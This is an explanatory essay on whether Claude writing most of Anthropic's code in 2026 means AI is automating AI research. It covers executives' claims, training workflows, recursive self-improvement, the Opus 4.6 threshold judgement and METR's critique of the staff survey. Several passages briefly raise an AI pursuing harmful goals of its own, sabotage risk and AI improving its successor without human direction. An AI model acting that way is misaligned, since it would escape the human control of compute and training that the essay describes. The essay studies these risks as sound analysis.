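# Whether Claude writing Anthropic's code amounts to AI automating AI research

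## What Anthropic said in February 2026 and what building a model involves

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose and computer code. It also sells Claude Code, a tool that programmers, including Anthropic's own staff, use to give Claude coding tasks. In early 2026, several of the company's leaders said that Claude now wrote all or nearly all of the code they or their teams produced. Because Anthropic builds AI models, commentators asked whether AI had begun to automate AI research and development (AI R&D), meaning all the work of making AI models more capable.

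The answer depends partly on which code the speakers meant and partly on how much of the work of building a model is writing code.

### The statements and their scopes

Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's product development group, Anthropic Labs, spoke at the Cisco AI Summit on 3 February 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* quotes him as saying, "Right now for most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing". He added that staff had "created all the right scaffolds around it to let us trust it". One of those scaffolds is Claude itself, instructed to review the code people submit for security holes and clumsy structure. Krieger also said, more vaguely, that "Claude is now writing Claude".

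The phrase "for most products" excludes some of Anthropic's products and anything the company writes that is not a product. Krieger was also talking about writing, as opposed to deciding what to write. Cisco's *Newsroom post-event recap* summarises his session as describing a shift of human attention towards product vision, architecture and decision-making.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it, had made a narrower and more checkable claim about himself. In December 2025 he wrote that Claude Code had written every line of his previous thirty days of work, which came to 259 pull requests (sets of changes proposed for a shared codebase), with 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed. The programmer Simon Willison copied the post to his weblog. In late January 2026 Cherny wrote that he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. He said the share of AI-written code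 across the rest of Anthropic was "pretty much 100%".

When Nolan (2026) asked Anthropic about Cherny's post for *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, a spokesperson said the company-wide figure was between 70 and 90 per cent. The figure for Claude Code, the product Cherny ran, was about 90 per cent. Both were lower than the 100 per cent Cherny reported for his own code. By June, Cherny was telling Fortune (2026) that Claude Code, too, was "100% written by Claude Code".

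Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a prediction about AI-written code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), he expected AI to write 90 per cent of the code within three to six months, and said that within twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He did not specify whose code he meant. He said programmers would still need to specify what the app is for, settle the overall design, fit the new code to code that others have written, and judge whether the design is secure.

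As a forecast about programming in general, this failed. Microsoft's chief executive put AI's share of his company's code at about 30 per cent in April 2025, and Nolan cites a study in *Science* from January 2026 which found that AI wrote about 29 per cent of Python functions by American programmers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The forecast was closer for Anthropic itself. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" inside Anthropic, but when Benioff pressed him he narrowed this to "many teams". Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, examined the claim soon afterwards in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It estimated that only a minority of teams had reached 90 per cent and that the company's average was nearer 50. Outsiders cannot check that estimate, because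 it rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, but it explains how people at Anthropic could give such different numbers in good faith.

| When | Who | Whose code | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Amodei (prediction) | Not specified | 90% in 3–6 months, perhaps nearly all in 12 |
| October 2025 | Amodei | "Many teams" at Anthropic | 90% |
| January 2026 | Cherny | His own | 100% |
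| January 2026 | Cherny | The whole company | "Pretty much 100%" |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | The whole company | 70–90% |
| February 2026 | Krieger | Most products | "Effectively 100%" |

The figures differ largely because people count different things. Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its shared codebase, for colleagues to build on or customers to run. Programmers also write a lot of code that is never merged, such as a script that draws one graph and is then discarded. Claude makes throwaway code very easy to produce, so its share is higher in a count that includes scripts than in a count of merged lines. Redwood Research thought that including every script of any use would have raised Anthropic's figure in late 2025 from around half to about 90 per cent. None of the speakers in January and February 2026 said which count he was using. The spokesperson's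 range also matches one that Amodei had given the previous September ("70, 80, 90%"), which suggests a rule of thumb more than a new measurement. Anthropic later published a measured share of merged code, which was more than 80 per cent as of May 2026.

Amodei does not put much weight on the number. In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him how many lines AI wrote compared with how much more productive it made people, and Amodei called the share of lines "a very weak criterion". He described five stages. In the first, a model writes 90 per cent of the code, and in the second it writes all of it. In the third, it does 90 per cent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos, and in the fourth it does all of today's tasks. Demand for engineers falls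 by 90 per cent only in the fifth. Krieger was describing the second stage, for most products at one company.

### What a coding agent does with a task

Until about 2025, programmers who wanted AI help typically asked a chatbot for a few lines of code and pasted them into a file. A coding agent, by contrast, is a model that writes, runs and corrects code by itself over many steps. Claude Code consists of a Claude model and a surrounding program, the harness, which lets the model search and edit files, run commands and look things up on the web.

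Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the outcome. Suppose an engineer types "fix the failing tests". (Tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should.) The agent might then:

1. run the tests to see which ones fail;
2. read the error messages;
3. search the codebase for the files involved;
4. read those files;
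5. edit them;
6. run the tests again.

If a test still fails, the new error message goes back to the model and the loop continues, sometimes for dozens of actions. The engineer can stop the agent or type a correction at any point. Depending on the settings, the agent either asks permission before every edit and command or proceeds while a separate filter blocks risky actions.

When the agent has finished, somebody turns the result into a pull request. At Anthropic, another instance of Claude then checks it for faults. eWeek's *'I Don't Write Code Anymore'* (2026) quotes a post in which Cherny said the company does this for every pull request. Engineers also review the code, and their reviews have become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

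Code that Claude wrote may still involve a good deal of human direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Those sessions come from Claude Code's users at large and may not reflect how Anthropic's own engineers work. But Cherny gave a similar account in February 2026, when people asked him why Anthropic was still hiring developers. He said someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next.

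### From an idea to a trained model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, and training sets their values. In the first and longest stage, a program running on a cluster of specialised chips feeds the model text and adjusts the numbers to make it better at predicting what comes next. Later stages reward it for useful answers and for completing tasks. Computing for a leading model is enormously expensive, so nobody tries an untested idea on the full-sized version. Most of the work consists of running cheaper tests to find out which ideas are worth trying at full size.

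Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how much of its own work the company has handed to Claude. The essay divides that work into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training runs. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Building a model involves alternating between the two.

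**Choosing an idea (research).** A researcher suspects that a model would reason better if its training text contained more worked mathematics. Dozens of other changes look about as promising, and colleagues favour different ones, so the researcher has to choose without knowing whether this one will work.

**Designing an experiment (research).** The researcher plans to train two small models that differ only in the share of mathematics in their training data, and to compare their scores on a set of problems. Researchers call a test that changes one component at a time an ablation. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a first-hand account of training a language model by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes such small tests as the start of every big model. The team picks an existing recipe as its baseline, then tests each change before committing to it. The researcher also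 has to decide how small the models can be before the comparison stops being informative, and which scores would count as success.

**Allotting compute (research).** Compute is the processing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments, and there is never enough for every idea. Giving chips to the mathematics experiment means that some other experiment waits. Dobson reports in *What training a world-class LLM looks like* that Hugging Face's experiments and debugging for SmolLM3, a small model, took more than 160,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). That was more than half as many as the final training run took. Scheduling jobs on the cluster is engineering, but deciding which jobs get the chips is a choice between experiments.

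**Writing the code (engineering).** Someone has to write the program that selects the mathematical text, change the training program to use it, and build the test that scores the results. If the idea works, someone has to make the code run fast on thousands of chips.

**Running it (engineering).** Hugging Face recalls training runs going wrong because of data-loading bugs at two in the morning, sudden jumps in the error rate, and a subtle fault in how the team had split the model across chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to list every task in AI R&D in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), much as the American government's O\*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation. It found over sixty. Those under "running" include monitoring training runs and fixing them when they fail, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the finished model available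 to users.

**Reading the result (research).** The model trained on more mathematics scores two points higher. The gain could be real, it could be luck, or the extra training text could have contained the test problems. The model may also have become worse at something nobody measured. The researcher has to decide how far to trust the result and whether to run the experiment again.

**Deciding what to scale up (research).** Finally, somebody decides whether the change goes into the next large model. Small experiments are an imperfect guide to this decision. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, reports that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale, so a small test can lead researchers to reject a good idea. Epoch AI gives deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of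 training as an example of a task that calls for "taste". Research taste is the ability to tell which problems, ideas and results are worth pursuing.

In practice, the boundary between these labels is less clear. An engineer who sees the error rate jump in the middle of a run has to interpret the result to work out whether the cause is a bug or the idea under test. The same person often does both kinds of work in an afternoon. Still, the two kinds of work take up different amounts of time. In 2024 Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers about their jobs, and *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* sorts their work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Epoch AI concluded that creating hypotheses and planning were vital but took up relatively little of a project's time. The participants disagreed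 widely about how fast automation would come, but all of them expected engineering tasks to be its main driver over the following five years.

An AI could therefore do most of the hours of work in a project while people still make the decisions that direct it. A yes-or-no question about whether AI "does" a task misses this distinction. Epoch AI instead rates each task on its list from 0 to 5. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction while a person makes the decisions. At level 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, it works with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it calls quite subjective.

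### Product code and training code

Krieger was talking about apps and tools, and none of the seven steps above involves building an app. In an interview with Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, Cherny listed what the Labs team had made in its early days: Claude Code, the desktop app, a feature called Skills, and MCP, a standard for connecting models to other software. This is product code, which is separate from the model and makes it useful to customers. Anthropic could rewrite the whole desktop app without changing the numbers that make up the model or making the model more capable.

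Training code is the software that produces those numbers. It prepares the data, runs the training across thousands of chips and tests the outcome. Krieger's sentence does not cover training code, but there are signs that people often no longer write it by hand. Amodei told Patel that some of his engineers now leave writing GPU kernels to Claude. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip. Faster kernels allow more training for the same money, so Claude was contributing to AI R&D in the ordinary sense. The spokesperson's figure of 70 to 90 per cent presumably includes both sorts of code, with no breakdown.

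Product code can also affect research indirectly. Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code in their own work, so an improvement to the tool may speed up their experiments even though it doesn't change the model. The share of lines that Claude wrote does not show how large that effect is.

"Claude is now writing Claude" conflates the products and the model, because both are called Claude. If it refers to the model, the phrase suggests recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own more capable successor, which then does the same. Some press coverage in February 2026 leaned toward this reading. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, wrote that the models had "reached a recursive milestone" and gave two examples. One was a statement by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, that its new model GPT-5.3-Codex had been "instrumental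 in creating itself". The other was Cowork, an Anthropic tool for managing files, which Cherny's team built in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. OpenAI's example concerns the making of a model, but Cowork is an app, not a successor to Claude. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as full autonomy in designing and developing the successor, and says "We are not there yet".

People who have looked at the same facts disagree about whether Claude's writing of Anthropic's code already amounts to AI automating AI research. Some say the automation is under way, because Claude already does most of the engineering and a growing part of the research. Others say that writing code is not doing research, because people still choose the problems, judge the results and decide what to scale up. A third view is that research can speed up well before AI leads it, because people who hand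 over the slow parts of their work can do more experiments while still choosing which to run.

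## The case that AI research is already being automated

People who hold this view claim that Claude already does a large part of the work of building new versions of Claude, that each version helps to make a better one, and that the part left to people is shrinking. They do not claim that Claude does this work alone. In March 2026, Evan Hubinger, who then led the Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in methods of giving AI models human values, told Time (2026) that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was "not a future phenomenon" but "a present phenomenon".

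Most people who make this claim work at AI companies. They can see evidence that outsiders can't, but Time points out that the companies also raise money on the promise that progress will accelerate. Time's reporters were more cautious than Hubinger and wrote that Anthropic "isn't quite there yet", because human scientists still guide Claude's progress. The two statements are compatible if Hubinger and the reporters meant different things by the term.

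### What the broad sense includes

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Anthropic's definition, full autonomy in designing a successor, is close to this. So is an Anthropic co-founder's description, in TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it*, of an AI that people could tell to make a better version of itself and then leave to do so alone.

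In this narrow sense, even the optimists treat recursive self-improvement as a forecast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thought in March 2026 that fully automated AI research could be as little as a year away. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, another of the company's founders, saw at least a 60 per cent chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, put the chance of full automation by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes her as calling it "a tall order".

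Other writers use the term more loosely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Huang describes a loop in which a system helps design, build and test a successor that is better at the same kind of work, so the next round can go faster or with less human help. Huang allows that the loop may be "weak, partial, and heavily supervised". Axios applies the term even more loosely, to Anthropic's remark that AI was "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself".

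Hubinger's remark fits either of the looser meanings. He was plainly right in the Axios sense, but that sense also covers a chatbot that helped a researcher with some statistics in 2023. Huang's version is more demanding because the model must help build a new one that is better at building models than it was. That claim is more interesting, and Anthropic's coding tool is the clearest example of how it could be true.

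### The loop through tools

Claude can help to build its successor even when it is working on a product. The route goes through Claude Code:

1. A Claude model, working inside Claude Code, writes improvements to Claude Code.
2. Researchers use the improved tool to write training code, run experiments and analyse the results.
3. The experiments lead to a better Claude model, and Anthropic puts that model inside Claude Code.
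4. The new model is better both at improving the tool and at helping the researchers, and the cycle starts again.

The first step was already routine by January 2026, as Nolan reported.

The history of Claude Code illustrates the third and fourth steps. Boris Cherny built a prototype in September 2024, his first month at Anthropic, and tested it by asking what music he was listening to. Claude opened his music player, took a screenshot and named the song. A better model later made the same tool far more useful. According to Time, the big change came in November 2025, when Anthropic released a model that could spot its own mistakes well enough for people to trust it with whole tasks. Cherny then stopped writing code entirely.

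The second step is the hardest to see from outside. One Anthropic researcher told Time about a colleague who was running six copies of Claude, each managing 28 more, for a total of 174 copies running experiments in parallel. The anecdote is second-hand, probably describes an extreme case, and doesn't show whether the experiments were worth running. Time also reported that Claude wrote 70 to 90 per cent of the code used in developing future models. This would be valuable evidence about training code, but a spokesperson had given Nolan the same range for the whole company, so Time's reporters may only have described that figure more narrowly.

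Harry Booth, one of the two reporters, calls the process a flywheel and writes in *Behind my first TIME cover* that Claude "is now accelerating the research that builds the next Claude". The acceleration may be small, however. If an experiment has to wait a week for chips, finishing its code a day earlier doesn't help. People also still decide which experiments to run and when to train the next model.

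Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one of its models had made its own training process more efficient, as Transformer recounts. This feedback loop is shorter than one that runs through a coding tool, because the model improved the training directly.

### Compilers helped to build their successors too

A sceptic could reply that software has worked like this for decades. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a chip can carry out, and developers routinely use the current version of a compiler to build the next one. In the 1950s programmers called this kind of software "automatic programming". Compilers saved a huge amount of labour, but nobody thinks they automated computer science. Perhaps Claude Code is just another very good tool. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa takes a similar view of Anthropic's figures. He thinks a growing share of AI-written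 code shows that the technology is helpful, but that this is well short of a great leap (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

The best reply is that compilers never took over open-ended tasks. A programmer has to specify exactly what a program should do before a compiler can translate it. Anthropic says that people working with Claude still supply the goal but "no longer need to supply the method".

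In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of model training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two or three days. A compiler could not have started this task, because nobody knew what was wrong.

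Anthropic also measured Claude's success on open-ended tasks in general, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended ones in May 2026, up from about 26 per cent six months earlier. These figures need some caution because another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and engineers presumably don't give Claude the problems they expect it to fail at. Still, even a much lower success rate would be enough to distinguish Claude from a compiler.

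A second difference between Claude and a compiler is that a more capable Claude can take on more of the work of building the next one. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, distinguishes a system that makes one improvement after another from a system that gets better at making improvements. Each step yields more than the last only in the second kind of system. Using a compiler to build a new compiler does not make it better at designing compilers, so people have to do the design work again each time.

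So the comparison with compilers understates what has changed. But finding the cause of a crash is engineering, and an engineer had already decided the crash was worth investigating. To show that AI is automating research, Anthropic also needs to argue what research mostly consists of.

### The argument from incremental progress

Anthropic gives that argument in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, where it answers the objection that choosing problems is what matters most. The reasoning goes as follows:

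1. Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart.
2. Between those ideas, AI advances mainly in small steps, as researchers "scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again".
3. Claude is now very good at that kind of work.
4. Therefore, AI can do much of the work that advances AI, even if it never has a field-changing idea.

Anthropic's examples of the rare ideas are the transformer, the network design used in today's leading language models, and the mixture-of-experts model, which saves computing by using only part of its network for each piece of text. Anthropic likens the rest of the work to the perspiration in Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration, and says that AI is taking over more and more of it.

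The first premise is probably true, but it covers only how often big ideas arrive, not how much they contribute. If much of recent progress depended on the transformer, an AI that did all the work between such ideas would account for a larger share of researchers' hours than of their results. Anthropic does not estimate how much progress comes from big ideas and how much from the work between them.

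The second premise has a bigger problem, because incremental research still requires judgement. Adding more worked mathematics to a model's training text is an incremental idea, but a researcher still has to pick it over other ideas and then judge whether the gain is real. Similarly, before a team can "scale something up", somebody has to choose what to scale. Anthropic effectively grants this elsewhere in the essay, where it describes day-to-day research as "largely a chain of these next-step decisions".

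The third premise is well supported for part of the cycle. Claude's work on the crashed training jobs is a clear case of seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is also very fast at optimising an experiment when somebody else has set the goal and the measure of success. There is less evidence that it is good at deciding what to try next.

Anthropic adds that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", since these determine how many experiments a company can run and how soon it gets the results. This supports the case for automation, but it also points to a limit, because Claude provides labour and not chips. As each experiment takes less human time, more experiments compete for the same compute. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. That makes it more important to choose well, and people still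 do most of the choosing.

A lot of AI progress comes from building things, running them and repairing them, and Claude now does a lot of that work. This supports the modest conclusion that the automation of AI R&D has started, but it doesn't show that the remaining human contribution is minor.

### Whether taste is one more ability

Anthropic's second argument is that research taste, the remaining contribution, may be "just another AI capability" that models fail at for a time and then get good at. The essay compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people think, and solving linguistic riddles, all of which models used to be bad at. According to Time, Anthropic executives did not expect Claude's research judgement to lag behind people's for long.

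Models learned to explain jokes even though nobody has a complete set of rules for what makes a joke funny. This answers one common reason for doubting that a machine could learn research taste, which is that people find it hard to say exactly what that taste consists of.

In other ways the two abilities are quite different. A model explaining a joke has the finished joke in front of it, and most readers can tell immediately whether the explanation is right. The equivalent in research would be explaining why a famous experiment was a good idea. Taste involves judging ideas before anyone knows how they will turn out, which is more like reading fifty new jokes and predicting which will make an audience laugh. These judgments also take a lot of compute to check, because someone may have to give an idea a large share of the company's chips to find out whether it deserved them.

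Taste in research may be harder for a model to learn than taste in jokes. The internet is full of jokes and discussions of jokes, but researchers rarely publish the ideas they abandoned or explain why. AI companies may be able to get around this because they have private records of their own researchers' work, including many decisions and their results.

Anthropic's list of examples is also selective because it includes only abilities that models acquired. A fairer test would start with everything models were bad at several years ago and measure how much of it they have since learned, and how quickly. Anthropic does have some more direct evidence from experiments in which newer models proposed better next steps than older ones, though they rarely improved on a researcher's choice when it was already good.

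Anthropic admits that the argument could fail. In one of the futures it considers, more compute and data do not give models the judgement, or taste, that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and further progress requires a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. That would also undermine the first argument, which set field-changing ideas aside because they are rare. If models need such an idea to acquire taste, research cannot be fully automated without it. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve, including harder-to-define ones such as the quality of Claude's code. But taste is harder to measure than code quality, so the curve is weaker evidence about taste than about programming.

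## The case that writing code is not doing research

One view is that the work still left to people is the research itself. A researcher chooses an experiment, designs it and works out what the result means, and the code is only a means of running it. On this view, Claude could write every line of code at Anthropic without automating AI research. The opposing view is that research taste is just one more ability, and if so, later models may take over the remaining work too.

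The argument goes like this:

1. AI models improve because people run well-chosen experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.
2. Writing code is one step in that process. Someone also has to choose the idea, design the experiment, allot the compute, read the result and decide what to scale up.
3. In February 2026, people at Anthropic still did those other things.
4. So Claude's share of the code, however high, doesn't show that AI was doing the research.

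A narrower objection is that Krieger's "most products" need not include training code. That reading is fair, but the case shouldn't rest on it, because Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's GPU kernels. The longer argument holds even if Claude writes all the training code.

Few people disputed the third premise at the time. In the remark about hiring that Willison (2026) reposted, even Cherny said that people still decided what to build. The disagreement is about how much the remaining steps matter, and whether anyone can separate them cleanly from the code.

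One of Amodei's figures suggests that the parts of the work other than writing code matter a lot. According to Stellar Moments, which summarises his February interview with Patel, he put the overall speed-up from AI models inside Anthropic at about 15 to 20 per cent, even though some engineers there no longer wrote any code. If writing code had been most of the work, handing it to Claude should have produced a much larger speed-up. But the figure doesn't show whether the rest of the time went to choosing experiments or to something else, such as reviewing Claude's code or waiting for chips.

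### Lambert's reasons

The most detailed version of this case is *Lossy self-improvement*, which Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open language models, published in Interconnects in March 2026. Lambert accepts that engineering "is becoming automated today" and that models have become central to building new models. But he doesn't expect models to take the best AI researchers' jobs soon, because those researchers offer "intuition and managing complexity", not implementation.

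Lambert's main reason is that the research an agent can do alone is too narrow. An agent does well when it has a single number to improve. His example is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets agents run experiments on GPUs to reduce a model's error on test data. But people don't always find a model with a lower error more useful, and a real project must satisfy many measures at once. Lambert thinks that in the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers are good at getting many ideas to work together in one model.

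Lambert's account describes well what makes the work hard, and it explains why a high score on a research benchmark can mislead. But the difficulty may not be permanent. A company could give an agent many measures instead of one, and some of the skill Lambert describes might turn out to be patient testing of combinations, which agents can do with little effort. He would presumably reply that there are too many possible combinations and that the goal is too vague. He expects models to level off at research for that reason.

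Lambert also cites the precedent of AutoML, a set of methods for automatically searching for better network designs and settings. It generated great excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed his job. I would not put much weight on this comparison.

A coding agent can write something nobody listed, unlike AutoML tools, which searched options a person had listed beforehand. Lambert himself expects language models to go further than AutoML did.

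Lambert's second reason is that people can direct only so many agents. A researcher who runs three or four at once gains a lot, and a few people can keep 30 or 40 busy. But he doubts that many people could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. If he is right, a researcher's supply of good ideas will limit how useful additional agents are.

Lambert's third reason is that people control the compute. Companies spend billions of dollars on it, and he thinks they are unlikely to let AI models use all of it for their own experiments. He admits that this doesn't slow research down much. Control of the compute is also weak evidence about who does the research. The head of a university department controls its budget, but the department's scientists are still doing science. Executives could keep approving large training runs long after AI models had begun to propose, design and interpret them.

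Lambert expects AI to move beyond engineering and take over "basic AI model research" as well, going from writing kernels to choosing network designs and running minor experiments. But he doubts it will find the next big change of approach. His view is closer to Anthropic's than the titles of their essays suggest, since Anthropic also distinguishes field-changing ideas from everyday progress. They disagree about whether everyday progress is enough for AI development to take off.

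In a post that Willison copied on 17 February, the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos called Claude Code "something close to a magic box". He puts in a question and gets a first answer after a few days of GPU time, with almost no human effort. He still supplies the question, but he used to get that first answer by cobbling something together himself or asking a student to run a quick test. Most people would say that a student who did this was taking part in research. The argument therefore succeeds against the claim that AI was doing research by itself, but is weaker against the claim that AI was doing some of it.

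### What researchers expected in 2024

AI researchers expected this division before coding agents were in wide use. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, gives the full results of Epoch AI's interviews with eight researchers and engineers, four of whom had worked on language models at leading companies or on leading open models. All eight expected AI to take over coding and debugging before it could create hypotheses or analyse results. Owen sorted the tasks by how easy they seemed to automate:

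| Outlook in 2024 | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Easier | Writing the first version of an experiment; debugging; monitoring training runs |
| Unclear | Planning an experiment in detail; making code more efficient; organising training across many chips |
| Harder | Choosing research directions; interpreting results |

The participants named several obstacles to automating the harder tasks. Research requires long chains of reasoning about new situations, and models do worse on problems far from their training data. Much of what researchers know is never published, so a model can't learn it by reading. Early mistakes can also do serious damage to a project. One participant said that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too.

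The order they predicted held up well, but most of them underestimated the speed. Only two of the eight expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain description. Claude Code was doing this about eighteen months after the interviews. Another participant thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent was an extremely optimistic upper limit. AI also began doing work from the middle row of the table, which includes making code more efficient, by writing GPU kernels. The interviews therefore support the claim that coding is easier to automate than judgement, but they are a poor guide to how soon AI will automate judgement.

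One participant questioned whether writing code can be separated from doing research. When you are doing something new, the participant argued, writing the code yourself makes you notice every decision it involves, and you need that knowledge later when something goes wrong. If this is right, a researcher who hands over the code may understand the experiment less well, and whoever writes the code makes some of the research decisions, including small ones the researcher never thought to specify. It would then be harder to maintain that Claude writes the code but does none of the research.

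### Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

By 6 February 2026, three days after Krieger's talk, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and the company's tests of it, includes a formal judgement on whether Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job.

Anthropic made this judgement under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules requiring more safeguards as models become more capable. The relevant threshold, AI R&D-4, is the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. A model that can do most of that person's short tasks must also work reliably over long periods to meet it. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must identify the main risks from the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it has reduced them.

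Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. The company could no longer show this with automated tests, because the model had passed most of them. One test was to speed up a program that trains a small language model. An expert's version ran 4 times as fast as the original program, and Opus 4.6's ran 34 times as fast. In another test, Opus 4.6 used an experimental set of tools to make a kernel 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model also scored 0.61 on a set of small research projects, where a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

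Lambert's distinction helps explain these scores. Someone else had chosen the problem and the measure of success, so a model could do very well without being able to decide what was worth optimising.

Because the tests were no longer useful, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act) could, within three months, make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had focused on Claude's heaviest users, but this one deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles.

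Eleven of the 16 said this was unlikely. Three said it was likely, and two said Opus 4.6 could already replace such a researcher. Some of these five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic asked all five what they had meant. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16.

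The respondents' comments are more informative than the count. They said Opus 4.6 could not manage a week-long task with the usual amount of ambiguity, and didn't understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. They also said it lacked taste in finding simple solutions and struggled to change its plans when it learned something new. One would expect these weaknesses if writing code and doing research are different abilities.

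But the respondents also complained that Opus 4.6 lost track of large codebases and missed consequences of its changes that the tests didn't cover. So it fell short in engineering as well as research judgement, and "Claude writes the code" evidently didn't mean that it could do an engineer's whole job. Still, several respondents found that, with some human guidance, it sometimes finished a task in less than a day that would take an entry-level researcher a week.

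Anthropic also checked its records of how staff used Claude Code and found a significant number of real research and engineering tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are more direct evidence than people's forecasts, although Anthropic didn't publish the number of tasks or what they were.

Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross it. It also chose to prepare a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. That makes it less likely that Anthropic reached its verdict just to avoid the extra work.

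Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded from the same evidence that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" being able to fully automate R&D in AI or other important fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. It added that the model might be approaching the level of entry-level staff on well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success. Deciding what the task is and what counts as success is a large part of research, so this exception is consistent with the view that coding and research are different.

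### METR's review

The survey was a thin basis for such an important conclusion. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz responded to Anthropic's reliance on it with "Yikes". He thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making these decisions was breaking down.

METR examined the survey much more closely, using the questions and other unpublished material that Anthropic provided. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports several faults in the survey.

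The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought there was a 45 per cent chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought there was a 1 per cent chance. A conclusion that the risk is very low depends on that difference. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent or letting people enter any number.

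The survey told staff in its opening line that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied that the model was more capable. It didn't ask the other eleven whether they had misunderstood the threshold in the opposite direction. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

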